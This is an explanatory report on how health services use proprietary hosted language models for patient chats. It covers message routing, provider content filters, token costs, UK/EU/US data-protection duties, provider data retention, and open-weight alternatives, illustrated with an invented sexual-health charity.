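# Relying on proprietary hosted language models in health services: data protection, vendor lock-in and open alternatives

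## What a hosted model is and how a health service comes to depend on it

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. A hosted model runs on the servers of a company, the provider, and other organisations send it text over the internet and receive a reply. Health organisations use such models to summarise records and draft letters. Some also offer patients a chat, on contraception or low mood for example, in which a hosted model writes the replies. The organisation that offers the chat and is responsible for it is called the service. OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, wrote when it launched its healthcare products in January that thousands of organisations had set up its programming interface for use under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The figure comes from the seller and does not separate patient chats from office work.

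A health service that uses a hosted model does not have to buy specialised computers or hire people to run them. But every message a patient types passes through the provider's computers, and the provider can change or withdraw the model.

### Weights, tokens and openness

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that result from training and determine its output. Inference means using the weights to compute a reply to a piece of text, without changing them. Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and providers charge by the token. The prompt is everything the service sends in one request, so it usually contains much more than the patient's latest message.

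Anyone who has a model's weights can run it. Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026) sort models on this basis in *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*. The developer of a proprietary model keeps the weights secret and lets customers use it only through a programming interface (API) or a licensed platform. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, but usually withholds the training data and code. A fully open-source model comes with its weights, training data and code, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and reproduce it. People who say "open model" usually mean an open-weight one. Versions of the same model can fall into different categories. Among the models that Tarabanis and colleagues tested, Mistral Large version 24.02 is proprietary and version 24.07 is open-weight.

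An open model can also be hosted. Tarabanis and colleagues ran their open-weight models on Amazon's cloud, with no hardware of their own. If a provider stops offering an open model, a health service can take the same weights to another provider or run them itself, which it can't do with a proprietary model because the weights aren't available to it.

### The path of one message

An invented British charity uses a proprietary model to run a text chat on sexual health and low mood. It handles 20,000 conversations a month, each with 12 turns, where a turn is one message from the patient and one reply. In the 2% that are crisis conversations, or 400 a month, the patient discloses suicidal thoughts, self-harm, abuse or some other immediate danger. One evening a patient writes that she has missed two pills and had sex at the weekend, and that some nights she wishes she were dead.

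Her phone sends this to the charity's server. The charity now holds the text and controls what happens to it, though the server may be in a cloud company's data centre. For example, *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* (Rader, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for staff at Boston Children's Hospital whose servers run on Amazon's cloud while the model runs on Microsoft's. The hospital keeps the conversation logs in its own encrypted database.

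The charity can stop a message before it reaches the model's provider only on its own server. Woebot Health, a US company, did this in a 2023 trial of a mental health app. According to Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, the company's own classifier checked everything participants typed, and the app never sent a flagged message to the language model. Instead, it offered the participant a list of helplines. The classifier's training labels defined concerning language as clear intent to harm oneself or others, or recent action of that kind. The charity's patient has expressed a wish but no intent, so a check built to that definition could well let her message through.

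The server then assembles the prompt, which starts with the charity's instructions on the model's role and tone, what it must avoid and when to give a helpline number. The charity can change these instructions at any time. Woebot's instructions, which clinicians helped to write, included rules against diagnosing and giving medical advice. The server then adds the earlier turns of the conversation, because the model retains nothing between requests, and finally the new message. OpenAI also offers to store the history itself, which saves some programming but means the provider keeps the conversation.

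On the provider's side, the prompt first passes through an input filter. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes one that uses classification models to check the prompt for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades each as safe, low, medium or high. By default, Microsoft blocks sexual and self-harm content of medium severity or above in both prompts and replies. That default suits a sexual health and low-mood service badly. In Microsoft's definitions, a personal account of self-harm that includes seeking professional help counts as low, but "fantasies, desire, wishes or personal experiences" of self-harm or suicide count as medium, as do explicit descriptions of sexual activity. The charity's patient has probably written a medium-severity message, which the default filter would block.

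When the filter blocks a prompt, the charity's server receives an error code (HTTP 400) and no reply. The patient then sees whatever the charity's programmers wrote for that case, which might be a helpline number and a handover to a person, or just "something went wrong". Because the server resends the conversation history with each new message, the blocked text can trigger the same error again unless the server removes it.

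The charity can change the filters' thresholds, but it needs Microsoft's approval to switch a filter off. Anyone auditing the settings should test them with sample messages rather than rely on the labels, because Microsoft describes the "Low" threshold in its documentation as the least restrictive, but also as the one that flags the most content. Microsoft trained and tested the filters in eight languages (English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese) and warns that accuracy may vary in others, so they may work differently for a patient who writes in Polish or Urdu. If the filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the charity's software has to check the response for an error notice.

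While the model runs, the provider holds the text, and it may keep a copy afterwards to check for misuse. The charity can choose which model version to call and change a few settings, such as the maximum length of a reply and the temperature, which affects how much the wording varies between runs. It cannot access the weights or decide when the provider retires that version.

The provider then runs the reply through an output filter that uses the same kind of classifiers. If the charity waits for whole replies, a filtered reply normally arrives empty, with a code giving the reason. Many chats instead stream the text, showing it as the model produces it. The text then stops where the filter acted, and the patient may be left with half a sentence about suicide. The charity can run its own checks on whatever arrives before the phone displays it. Woebot's server tested each reply against formatting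 rules and a list of banned words.

Patients notice when this chain cuts a conversation short. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, a 2026 study of adolescents' views, one participant had tried several AI therapy tools that ended the conversation when it turned to self-injury, and added, "sometimes I need to talk about it." A patient cannot tell whether the provider's filter, the model's training or the app's own rules ended the conversation, and the health service can tell only if it records the error codes.

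### What the charity sends in a month

The charity's instructions take 1,500 tokens, an average patient message 60 and an average reply 200. Each request resends the conversation so far, so it is longer than the last. At turn *k* the input is 1,500 + 60*k* + 200(*k* − 1) tokens.

| Turn | Instructions | Patient's messages so far | Earlier replies | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
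| 1 | 1,500 | 60 | 0 | 1,560 | 200 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 120 | 200 | 1,820 | 200 |
| 12 | 1,500 | 720 | 2,200 | 4,420 | 200 |
| All 12 | 18,000 | 4,680 | 13,200 | 35,880 | 2,400 |

Across 20,000 conversations, that comes to 717.6 million input tokens and 48 million output tokens a month, in 240,000 requests. Half of the input is the charity's own instructions, sent repeatedly. Letting OpenAI store the conversation history would not reduce the bill, because OpenAI charges for all the earlier tokens in the chain either way. If the charity ran an open model itself, that model would have to process the same volume.

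Resending affects privacy as well as cost. If a patient mentions an abusive partner in her third message, the charity's server transmits that sentence ten times, each time with everything else she has said up to then. A request sent late in a conversation therefore contains nearly all of it, as would any copy the provider kept.

### Buying from the developer or from a cloud company

The charity could get the same proprietary model from its developer or through a cloud company, and this choice determines which company holds the patient's words and under which contract. The developer's servers receive the messages if the charity opens an account with the developer, whereas a cloud company runs the model in its own data centres. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models this way through Azure. It states that prompts and replies are not available to OpenAI and that the models it runs have no contact with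 OpenAI's own services. Microsoft reserves the right to have its own employees read flagged text, unless it has approved the customer for an exemption.

The company that sells access to a model does not always run it. Microsoft processes the prompts for the catalogue models it hosts itself and does not pass them to the models' makers. Microsoft also sells access to Claude, Anthropic's model family, but according to a reply on Microsoft's question-and-answer site that cites the company's documentation, Claude runs on infrastructure managed by Anthropic, which processes the text. A forum reply is weak evidence for a contract decision, but it is reason enough to ask the seller whose servers run each model.

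Some health services reach a model through another company's platform. Melbourne Sexual Health Centre, Australia's largest public sexual health clinic, built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with the same instructions and reference material, one on the chatbot-making website chatbotbuilder.io and one on Azure. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information* (Latt, Aung and colleagues, 2025) compared their answers to 195 real questions from the clinic's phone line, as rated by three sexual health physicians. Among the 192 questions that the clinic's nurses had answered correctly, the chatbotbuilder.io version was right 85.2% of the time and the Azure version 69.3%. Much of the gap came from a setting, available only on Azure, that confined the chatbot to the supplied material. On the questions the Azure version was able to answer, the figures were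 83.9% and 79.2%. The clinic did not let patients use either chatbot. The comparison suggests that a model's test results may not carry over from one platform to another.

### SARHAchat, and how dependence builds up

SARHAchat, a contraceptive counselling chatbot from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, is an example of a small team building on a hosted model. According to UNC's *Trust SARHAchat with your reproductive health questions* (2026), a computer scientist and a nursing professor who is also a midwife started the project in 2024, and it gained momentum from a $36,000 seed grant. The chatbot uses OpenAI's GPT-4 through the API. The team could not realistically have trained its own model on that budget.

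The team built the system around the model. *SARHAchat* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in five stages: the user's aims, her preferences, her medical history, a recommendation, and a summary to download and take to a clinician. The team's software tracks the stage and supplies the matching instructions. It also uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it finds passages in a store of current clinical guidance and adds them to the prompt, so that the reply does not rely on GPT-4's training alone. Brennan's protocol for a study with rural young adults, *Trust-Centered Design and Feasibility Evaluation of an AI-Enabled Conversational Health Tool*, adds rules that detect mentions of sexual assault, partner violence or a mental health crisis and refer the user to a clinician or a helpline.

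This work appears to have made the chatbot safer. Medical experts rated 169 conversations with SARHAchat and 169 with an earlier version that gave ChatGPT only the user's questions and some documents. On medical safety, 98.22% of SARHAchat's conversations passed, against 85.21% for the earlier version. Thirteen times, the earlier version recommended a contraceptive that was unsafe given the user's medical history, which SARHAchat never did. Three SARHAchat conversations still contained wrong or incomplete information about a contraceptive method. The conversations came from test sessions with health professionals and from simulated patients, so the results are weaker evidence of how SARHAchat would perform with real users, who may be young, frightened and typing in fragments.

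The results also come from a particular pairing of software and model. The team owns the stage instructions, guidance store and rules, and could keep them if it changed provider, but only another round of expert rating could show whether they would produce the same 98% with a different model. This matters because Brennan, whose protocol names GPT-4, expects to start recruiting for the pilot in January 2027, after the shutdown date of 23 October 2026 that OpenAI's *Deprecations* set for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

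SARHAchat's privacy promises similarly cover only how the team itself handles conversations. UNC tells users that the chatbot requires no account, collects no personally identifiable information, and lets developers view conversations only through encrypted systems. For the study, Brennan will keep the conversations on Amazon's cloud until the analysis is finished. But each message still has to reach OpenAI to get a reply, and what happens to it there depends on OpenAI's terms.

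Woebot's trial used a different OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, on Azure, and its evidence is likewise tied to that model. The researchers reviewed all 2,207 replies the model generated for the 81 participants in the arm that used it and found no breach of their rules. They had excluded anyone who reported suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or a suicide attempt in the past year, so the trial provides little evidence about the charity's 400 crisis conversations.

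The charity would reach the same position by similar steps. Its staff would spend weeks adjusting the 1,500 tokens of instructions until the model handled disclosures acceptably (one researcher in Melbourne needed about four weeks to develop the first chatbot there), and clinicians would then approve what they had seen that model do. From then on, the charity would rely on the provider for more than computing. It would need to know whether it may send the data at all, because the messages concern sex, mental health and sometimes abuse, and another company would process every one of them. It would also need to know whether and for how long it could keep the model it tested, and whether it could switch to another provider or an open model without giving the patients in those 400 conversations worse help than they get now.

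## What data-protection law asks of the service and its provider

Privacy law in the UK, the EU and the US allows the charity to send its patients' messages to a hosted model if the charity meets certain conditions. It must meet most of them before any patient sends a message.

Because the charity is British, the main laws that apply to it are the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018. The UK GDPR began as a copy of the EU's 2016 regulation, and the articles that matter here keep the same numbers and nearly the same wording. If the charity also offers the chat to people in Ireland or France, the EU version applies to their conversations. US law matters if the charity accepts American patients or an American clinic hires it.

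### Who decides, and on what legal ground

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. The charity is the controller, because it decided to offer the chat and chose whom to offer it to and what to keep. The company that runs the model is a processor as long as it uses the messages only to produce the charity's replies. The cloud company that hosts the charity's server is another processor.

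Whether a company is a controller or a processor depends on what it does, whatever the contract calls it. Under Article 28, a processor that sets its own purposes for using data becomes a controller for that use. A provider that trained its next model on the conversations for its own benefit would therefore need its own legal ground for using the sexual and mental health history of people who had never dealt with it. Abuse monitoring, in which the provider checks prompts and replies for misuse, is harder to classify because the provider does it partly for itself. The charity should check which role the provider accepts in the contract for this monitoring.

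The charity needs a legal ground from the general list in Article 6, such as legitimate interests, and an exception under Article 9. Article 9 otherwise bans the use of "special category" data, including data about health, sex life and sexual orientation. The patient who wrote about missed pills, sex at the weekend and wishing she were dead disclosed data about both her health and her sex life in one message.

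Explicit consent is the most familiar exception. The patient agrees to a clear statement of what the charity will do with her messages. The charity can ask for this on the first screen of the chat, but consent counts only if she gives it freely, which is open to doubt when she is frightened and has nowhere else to turn. She can withdraw consent later, and the charity must then stop using the messages and usually has to delete them.

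Article 9 also allows processing without consent to provide health care, if the person responsible for the processing is a professional bound by secrecy or, in the UK, someone else with a legal duty of confidentiality. A charity whose clinicians supervise the chat can probably rely on this exception. The Data Protection Act adds a condition for confidential counselling, advice or support where the organisation cannot reasonably obtain consent or where asking for it would harm the service. This condition suits the 400 crisis conversations a month, because a consent form could well end a conversation with a suicidal patient. To use it, the charity must keep a short written policy explaining how it complies and how long it holds the data.

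The counselling condition also helps the charity handle data about people who never use the chat. When a patient mentions an abusive partner, the charity receives an allegation that an identifiable man committed a crime, and Article 10 separately restricts the use of such data. The patient's consent does not cover him, and the charity could not reasonably be expected to ask him for consent.

In the UK, an online service that relies on a child's consent normally needs a parent's agreement if the child is under 13. The Data Protection Act exempts preventive and counselling services from that rule. The charity therefore need not contact the parents of a 12-year-old who asks about contraception, but it still has to judge whether she understands what she is agreeing to.

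### The processor contract and the impact assessment

Article 28 allows the charity to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and only under a written contract. The contract must describe the data, the people it concerns, the purpose and the duration. It must also bind the provider to:

- act only on the charity's documented instructions, including on transfers abroad
- put its staff under a duty of confidentiality
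- keep the data secure
- engage other companies (sub-processors) only with the charity's authorisation, and on the same terms
- help the charity answer patients' requests, handle breaches and carry out impact assessments
- delete or return the data when the contract ends
- give the charity the information it needs to check compliance, and allow audits.

In practice a charity of this size accepts the provider's standard agreement and can negotiate little of it, but someone auditing the arrangement can still check the parts that vary. If the charity has given general authorisation for sub-processors, the provider must announce changes and the charity must be able to object, so someone there has to read the announcements. If a cloud company passes messages on to the model's developer, the developer should appear on the list of sub-processors. Large providers commonly offer certificates and auditors'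 reports instead of an on-site inspection, and the charity should hold current copies.

Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to put people at high risk, and lists large-scale use of special category data as an example. The GDPR does not define "large scale", but the charity handles 240,000 conversations a year, 4,800 of them crisis conversations, and could not plausibly argue that its processing is less than large-scale.

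In the assessment, the charity has to describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to patients and set out measures against them. For the chat, the description would follow one message from phone to provider and back, and would record that each request resends the whole conversation. The charity would also have to judge whether the model needs all of it. Sending only the last few turns would expose less data, but a model that no longer has the disclosure from turn 3 may give a dangerous answer at turn 12. The risks include a leak at the provider, provider staff reading messages, a filter that blocks a patient in crisis, and wrong advice. The measures would include keeping names and phone numbers out of prompts, agreeing a deletion period, and routing every blocked message to a person.

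If a high risk remains after these measures, Article 36 requires the charity to consult the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, before it starts processing the data. The charity must also review the assessment when the risk changes, for example when it moves to another provider or model.

### What the European Health Data Space adds

The European Health Data Space is an EU regulation that came into force in March 2025 and applies in stages, mostly from March 2027. It strengthens patients' access to their electronic records across borders and sets requirements for record systems. Wellness apps that claim to work with those systems will need a label.

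The regulation also creates a system for reusing health data. From March 2029, organisations that hold such data will have to supply it to national bodies, which can grant permits to use it for research, policy work and the training and testing of AI. Makers of wellness apps count as holders, though the smallest firms are exempt. Patients can opt out of having their data reused. An Irish counterpart of the charity might therefore have to find and export its conversations on request. The British charity has no such duty unless it operates in the EU. The regulation does not ban hosted models, and organisations that use them still need an Article 28 contract.

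### Who HIPAA covers

Whether HIPAA applies depends on what kind of organisation holds the data. According to *Are You a Covered Entity?*, guidance from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the law covers health plans, clearinghouses that convert billing data, and care providers who submit transactions such as insurance claims electronically. Ohio State University also lists eligibility inquiries and referral authorisation requests among these transactions, and explains that using email does not bring a provider under the law.

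Many apps that discuss health, including most wellness and companion apps, fall outside this definition because they never bill an insurer. The law firm Epstein Becker Green applies the same reasoning to the consumer health products that OpenAI and Anthropic launched in January 2026. People can connect their medical records to these products, but the privacy protections come from the companies' own terms and general consumer law.

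The charity bills nobody, so HIPAA would not cover it even if Americans used the chat. But if an American clinic that files electronic claims hired the charity to run a chat for its patients, the charity would become a "business associate" under HIPAA, meaning a contractor that handles patient data for a covered organisation. The model's provider would become one too, as the charity's subcontractor.

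### What a business associate agreement must contain

Each link in that chain needs a contract, the business associate agreement (BAA). Guidance from HHS, the US Department of Health and Human Services, lists ten things that the contract must do:

1. Set out which uses and disclosures of patient data the contract allows and requires.
2. Bar all others, except those that the law requires.
3. Require appropriate safeguards, including those in HIPAA's Security Rule for electronic data.
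4. Require the contractor to report any use outside the contract, including breaches.
5. Require it to supply data when patients ask for copies, corrections or a list of disclosures.
6. Hold it to the Privacy Rule wherever it carries out one of the covered organisation's own duties.
7. Open its practices, books and records on patient data to HHS.
8. Require it to return or destroy the data at the end, if feasible.
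9. Bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions.
10. Let the covered organisation end the contract over a serious violation.

The first and second terms determine whether a provider may train on patients' messages. A note in HHS's sample clauses advises the parties to specify whether the contractor may strip identifying details from the data and how it may then use the result. HIPAA does not protect data once it has been properly de-identified, so a clause that looks routine could let a provider reuse the conversations in that form. Free text is difficult to de-identify, since a patient may name her school or describe an event that her whole town knows about.

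The guidance leaves other details to negotiation. HIPAA gives a contractor up to 60 days to report a breach, so a clinic that wants to know within two days has to write that into the agreement. The words "if feasible" in the eighth term can also allow a provider to keep some data after the contract ends, and the clinic should ask which data that would be.

A HIPAA business associate agreement (BAA) and a GDPR Article 28 contract overlap heavily, but neither replaces the other. The GDPR gives the customer a say over new sub-processors and a right to audit, while the BAA requires the contractor to make its records available to the regulator. A charity working for both British patients and an American clinic would need both contracts.

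### Where the HIPAA revisions stand

In December 2024 HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule in its *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Strengthen Cybersecurity*. Contractors would have to confirm in writing every 12 months, based on an expert's analysis, that they have the required technical safeguards. Organisations would have to encrypt patient data, with few exceptions, and keep an up-to-date map of where it travels. For a chat, that map would include the route to the model.

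The proposal is not law. HHS had aimed to finish it in May 2026, but the EHR Association, which represents makers of electronic health record software, reports in *The Security Snooze Button* (2026) that the department has reclassified it as a long-term action with a target of July 2027. In November, the association still described the rule as off the current agenda in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026). It also complained there that the draft requires encryption to "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any.

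The proposal drew more than 4,700 comments, many of them about cost. HHS had allowed two hours for a yearly compliance audit, whereas the association put the total compliance work for a single software developer at over 12,700 hours. The two figures measure different things, and the association's members would pay for the work, but the gap helps explain the delay. The law firm Alston & Bird thinks some version of the rule remains likely (*HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027*, 2026). Until a new rule takes effect, the existing Security Rule applies, and a service can ask for the yearly written confirmation in its contract with the provider.

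HHS did finish a separate revision of the Privacy Rule. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the revision's effective date as 19 January 2027. Covered organisations then have 180 days to comply, and longer to amend qualifying BAAs, according to Pennic (2026) in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*. They will have to answer a patient's request for records within 15 days instead of 30, with one possible extension of 30 days. A clinic that counts chat conversations as part of the record needs a provider that can hand over any it holds within that time.

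### American services outside HIPAA

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces a Health Breach Notification Rule for organisations that HIPAA does not cover. FTC guidance states that the rule applies to both businesses and nonprofits. This matters for a charity because the agency's better-known power to act against unfair or deceptive practices generally does not cover genuine nonprofits. The rule also applies to foreign organisations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Finalizes Expansion of Health Breach Notification Rule's Broad Applicability* (2024).

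Under this rule, disclosing identifiable health data without the person's authorisation is a breach, even if no hacker is involved. The service must then notify the people affected, the FTC and sometimes the media. Companies that process data for the service must tell it when they discover a breach. FTC guidance lists a maximum penalty of $51,744 per violation, which the agency adjusts for inflation. In the first case under the rule, in 2023, the prescription-discount company GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million after sharing users' health information with Facebook, Google and others.

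The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule*, as amended in 2024, clarifies that it covers the developers of many health apps, but only if the app has the technical capacity to draw information from more than one source. The charity's chat receives only what the patient types, so it might not be covered. It probably would be if the charity linked it to a period tracker or a phone's calendar. A privacy notice promising American users that the charity never shares conversations would be risky, since every message goes to the provider.

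States add their own laws. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers organisations of any size, including nonprofits, that offer services to people in the state. It protects information on mental, reproductive and sexual health. An organisation needs consent to collect more data than the requested service requires, and separate consent to share it. Passing data to a processor under a binding contract does not count as sharing. The organisation must publish a dedicated health-data privacy policy and delete data on request, and patients can sue. California has extended its medical confidentiality law to digital services for mental health and for reproductive or sexual health, so an app on either of the charity's subjects can have a medical provider's duties there even if HIPAA does not cover it.

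### The documents the charity would hold

| Document | Source of the duty | What the charity's version contains |
|---|---|---|
| Record of processing | GDPR, Article 30 | Purposes, types of data, recipients (server host and model provider), deletion periods |
| Note of legal grounds, with policy document | GDPR, Articles 6 and 9; Data Protection Act, Schedule 1 | The ground for ordinary conversations and the one for crisis conversations, with reasons |
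| Impact assessment | GDPR, Article 35 | The path of a message, necessity, risks, measures, date of next review |
| Processor contracts | GDPR, Article 28 | One with the server host, one with the model provider, and the current sub-processor lists |
| Privacy notice | GDPR, Article 13 | That a model writes the replies, which companies receive the messages, how to object or complain |
| Breach procedure and log | GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Who decides, out of hours, whether to notify the regulator within 72 hours |
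| Appointment of a data protection officer | GDPR, Article 37 | Name, contact details and independence from the team that runs the chat |
| BAAs and security risk analysis | HIPAA | Needed only if the charity works for a covered American organisation |
| Separate health-data policy | Washington's Act | Needed only if the charity offers the chat to people in Washington |

If the provider handles messages outside the UK, the charity also needs transfer documents. An auditor should compare the privacy notice with the contracts, because different people often write them and the notice may still name a previous provider.

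### Does the law forbid sending patient data to a hosted model?

Research papers on open models often begin by claiming that data-protection law bars health services from using proprietary hosted models. *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Jonker, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) says that the GDPR and HIPAA "often strictly prohibit" sending health records to outside companies' APIs, but it cites a 2023 medical review and no provision containing such a ban. *OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 172 open models, goes further and argues that proprietary cloud services "fundamentally conflict" with both laws. Earlier, the same paper more accurately describes HIPAA as prohibiting cloud AI "without proper safeguards".

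Bi and colleagues give three reasons for a conflict: patient data travels to external servers, the provider can see the data that customers use for fine-tuning (further training on examples), and institutions lose control over whether the data is used to improve the model. The first is true of every outside processor, and Article 28 and the BAA exist to regulate it. In the US, HHS says that a covered organisation may store or process electronic patient data in a cloud service if it has a BAA with the company and otherwise complies with the rules. The contract has to settle the other two concerns, which are about what the provider may do with the data. A provider that went beyond its BAA would be directly liable under HIPAA.

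Boston Children's Hospital already works this way. Rader and colleagues report that its business associate agreement (BAA) with Microsoft covered everything staff sent to OpenAI's models on Azure, and that the hospital's system sent patient information without removing identifying details. The connection was encrypted and worked only from inside the hospital's private network. Over 14 months, 1,134 employees used the chatbot. The example is more useful to the charity on the legal question than on the practical one, because the users were staff, whose messages differ from those of a distressed patient writing at night. OpenAI also offers healthcare organisations a separate version of ChatGPT with HIPAA-compliant options, according to Epstein Becker Green.

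The claim does hold where there is no contract. A nurse who pastes a patient's message into a personal chatbot account discloses it to a company that has no contract with her employer. Providers also exclude some of their products from the BAAs they sign, so a service with a BAA may still use a feature that the agreement does not cover. Some countries restrict where health data may go, and a hospital, funder or ethics committee can set stricter rules than the law.

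The GDPR also supports a weaker legal argument for open models, one that the research papers rarely make. It requires the charity to use no more data than its purpose needs and to justify the processing as proportionate. If an open model on the charity's own computers could counsel patients equally well, the charity would have to explain in its impact assessment why it still sends 240,000 intimate conversations a year to another company. Cost, security or better handling of crisis conversations could each be a good reason, but the charity needs evidence for any reason it gives.

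In *Influence of structured output constraints*, a study from University Hospital Bonn, Bahaaeldin, Nowak and colleagues (2026) write that running proprietary models on company servers "raises data protection and governance concerns", and that these concerns make open models attractive to hospitals that want to keep data on site. The team tested its models on 100 radiology request forms that a radiologist had written to imitate real ones, so no model received any patient's data. A service comparing providers can do the same with invented conversations before signing a contract.

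### What changes if the charity runs an open model

If the charity runs an open model on its own hardware, the developer that published the weights never receives any messages, so it is not a data processor and the charity needs no data contract with it. The charity's other obligations stay nearly the same. It still needs legal grounds, an impact assessment and a privacy notice, and must still answer patients' requests and report breaches.

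A service that runs an open model on rented hardware, rather than its own, still has a processor. Under 2016 HHS guidance, which National Law Review summarises, a cloud company that stores patient data is a business associate even if the data is encrypted and the company has no key. HHS rejected the argument that such a company resembles an internet provider that only carries traffic. If the charity ran an open model on Amazon's servers, it would have a processor contract with Amazon instead of one with a model provider.

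If the charity hosted the model itself, it would also have to take over work that a provider's specialists do, such as patching servers and looking for intruders, for a machine holding thousands of accounts of self-harm and abuse. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If the charity fine-tuned an open model on past conversations, the resulting weights might therefore be personal data, which it could not share freely.

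### Limits on AI therapy

Some laws restrict what a chatbot may do for a patient, whether its model is proprietary or open. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars companies and other organisations from offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administration and support, but not for therapeutic communication with clients. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. The law defines therapy as services that diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental health, and exempts peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. It would not cover the charity's answers about contraception, but it could well cover the charity's conversations about low mood if the charity accepted users in Illinois.

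Utah's law, in effect since May 2025, regulates but does not ban generative AI that holds conversations like those a person would have with a licensed therapist. According to Epstein Becker Green, it requires disclosure that the user is talking to AI, limits advertising, and restricts the use and sale of personal information. A service operating in several states therefore must check each state's rules, and may need to block or change the low-mood part of its chat in some of them. In Europe and the UK, a chatbot that claims to treat depression may also count as a medical device, and changes to its model would then fall under medical-device rules.

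## What providers keep, who may read it, and the exceptions

A processor contract binds the provider to the charity's instructions, but practical details, such as how long the provider keeps a message and which of its staff can open it, are mostly in documentation that the provider revises as its products change. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* lists three questions for anyone reading that documentation: where the company stores the text, how long it keeps it, and what it does with it, such as training on it or showing it to people. The answers vary by provider, by product and, since June 2026, by model.

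### Default logs and how to get out of them

OpenAI has not trained its models on text sent through its API since March 2023, unless the customer opts in. However, it keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days for nearly every API feature. These logs can contain prompts, replies and classifier results. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or another person from harm.

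At any moment, the log would hold about a month of the charity's conversations, including about 400 crisis conversations. A patient's first message would appear in it twelve times, because every request resends the conversation history.

OpenAI offers two arrangements that keep prompts and replies out of these logs. It must approve the customer for either one, and the customer then becomes responsible for its users' compliance with OpenAI's policies. Under the first, modified abuse monitoring, the customer can still use every feature, including those that store conversations. Under the second, zero data retention, OpenAI also ignores any setting in a request that asks it to store the conversation.

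OpenAI's Responses API, which can hold the conversation history for the customer, stores each response for at least 30 days unless the request turns storage off. Under modified monitoring, if a programmer at the charity left storage on, OpenAI would keep patients' conversations even though the abuse logs contained none. OpenAI's summary table gives the stored state for this feature as "None, see below for exceptions", and the 30-day default appears only in the notes.

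On Azure, Microsoft uses software, including language models, to check prompts and replies for signs of recurring misuse. This automated review does not store the text. When it finds such signs, it may select a sample for people to read, and Microsoft stores text for those readers separately. Under Microsoft's version of modified abuse monitoring, the storage and human review stop, but the automated review can continue. Microsoft invites applications for this exception from "managed customers", which usually means organisations with their own Microsoft account team, so a small charity may not qualify.

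Under zero data retention, Anthropic does not store prompts or replies after it returns the answer. It still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so a record that a request appeared to involve self-harm could be kept even though the request is not. Its default is less clear. *API and data retention* states that Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except for its strongest models, but it also calls the ordinary account setting "Standard data retention (30-day retention)". The charity should ask Anthropic which applies to its account and keep the written answer.

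### Who reads flagged text, and how to check the setting

Microsoft restricts human review to authorised employees, who look up individual requests from secured workstations after a manager approves access. They can open text only if the monitoring system has flagged it or it is part of a pattern that looks abusive. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers work there. The UK is outside that area, so the charity cannot assume the same for a British deployment.

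According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, similar limits apply to the conversations it retains from its strongest models. No employee can read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that automated systems flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records every access.

OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* also allows it to share flagged content with an outside company that helps with the review and keeps samples only while the review lasts. The passage covers custom chatbots built inside ChatGPT as well, so the charity should ask whether it applies to an API account.

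In each case the reviewer's job is to find misuse. If a flag led a reviewer to open the conversation of the patient who wished she were dead, the reviewer would probably be unable to contact her, and counselling her would not be part of the job. The charity's own staff have to contact and counsel her, and they should not assume that a provider's reviewer will alert them.

An auditor can check most of these settings directly. On Azure, the Overview page of the charity's AI resource has a "JSON view" link, which opens a list of capabilities. If Microsoft has turned off storage for abuse monitoring, the list contains an entry called ContentLogging with the value "false". If storage is on, the entry is missing, which an auditor searching for "true" could mistake for logging being off.

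OpenAI shows the setting on a Data retention tab in the organisation's data controls. Each project can inherit the organisation's setting, have its own or be set to "None", which turns the protection off for that project. An approval letter for the organisation therefore does not show whether messages from the live chat are protected, and the auditor needs to check the project whose key the chat uses.

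Anthropic enables zero retention separately for each organisation account, and an administrator can switch individual workspaces back to 30-day retention. Anthropic rejects requests to its strongest models from zero-retention workspaces, so a normal reply from one of these models means the workspace retains data, unless Anthropic has granted the account an exception.

### What zero retention leaves out

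The largest gap is in features that must store data to work. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps uploaded files, fine-tuning jobs, test runs on its evaluation service and conversations saved through its Conversations API until the customer deletes them. A team that tested new instructions by uploading a few hundred real conversations to the evaluation service would leave copies there until it deleted them.

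Anthropic similarly keeps batch jobs for 29 days and files until the customer deletes them or a set expiry date passes. Its zero-retention arrangement also excludes the Claude Console, the website where developers try out prompts. If someone at the charity pasted a patient's conversation into the Console to find out why a reply went wrong, zero retention would cover the original chat but not that copy. Anthropic doesn't block the excluded features under zero retention. For accounts with its HIPAA configuration, the API rejects most of them with an error, which protects better against a programmer's mistake.

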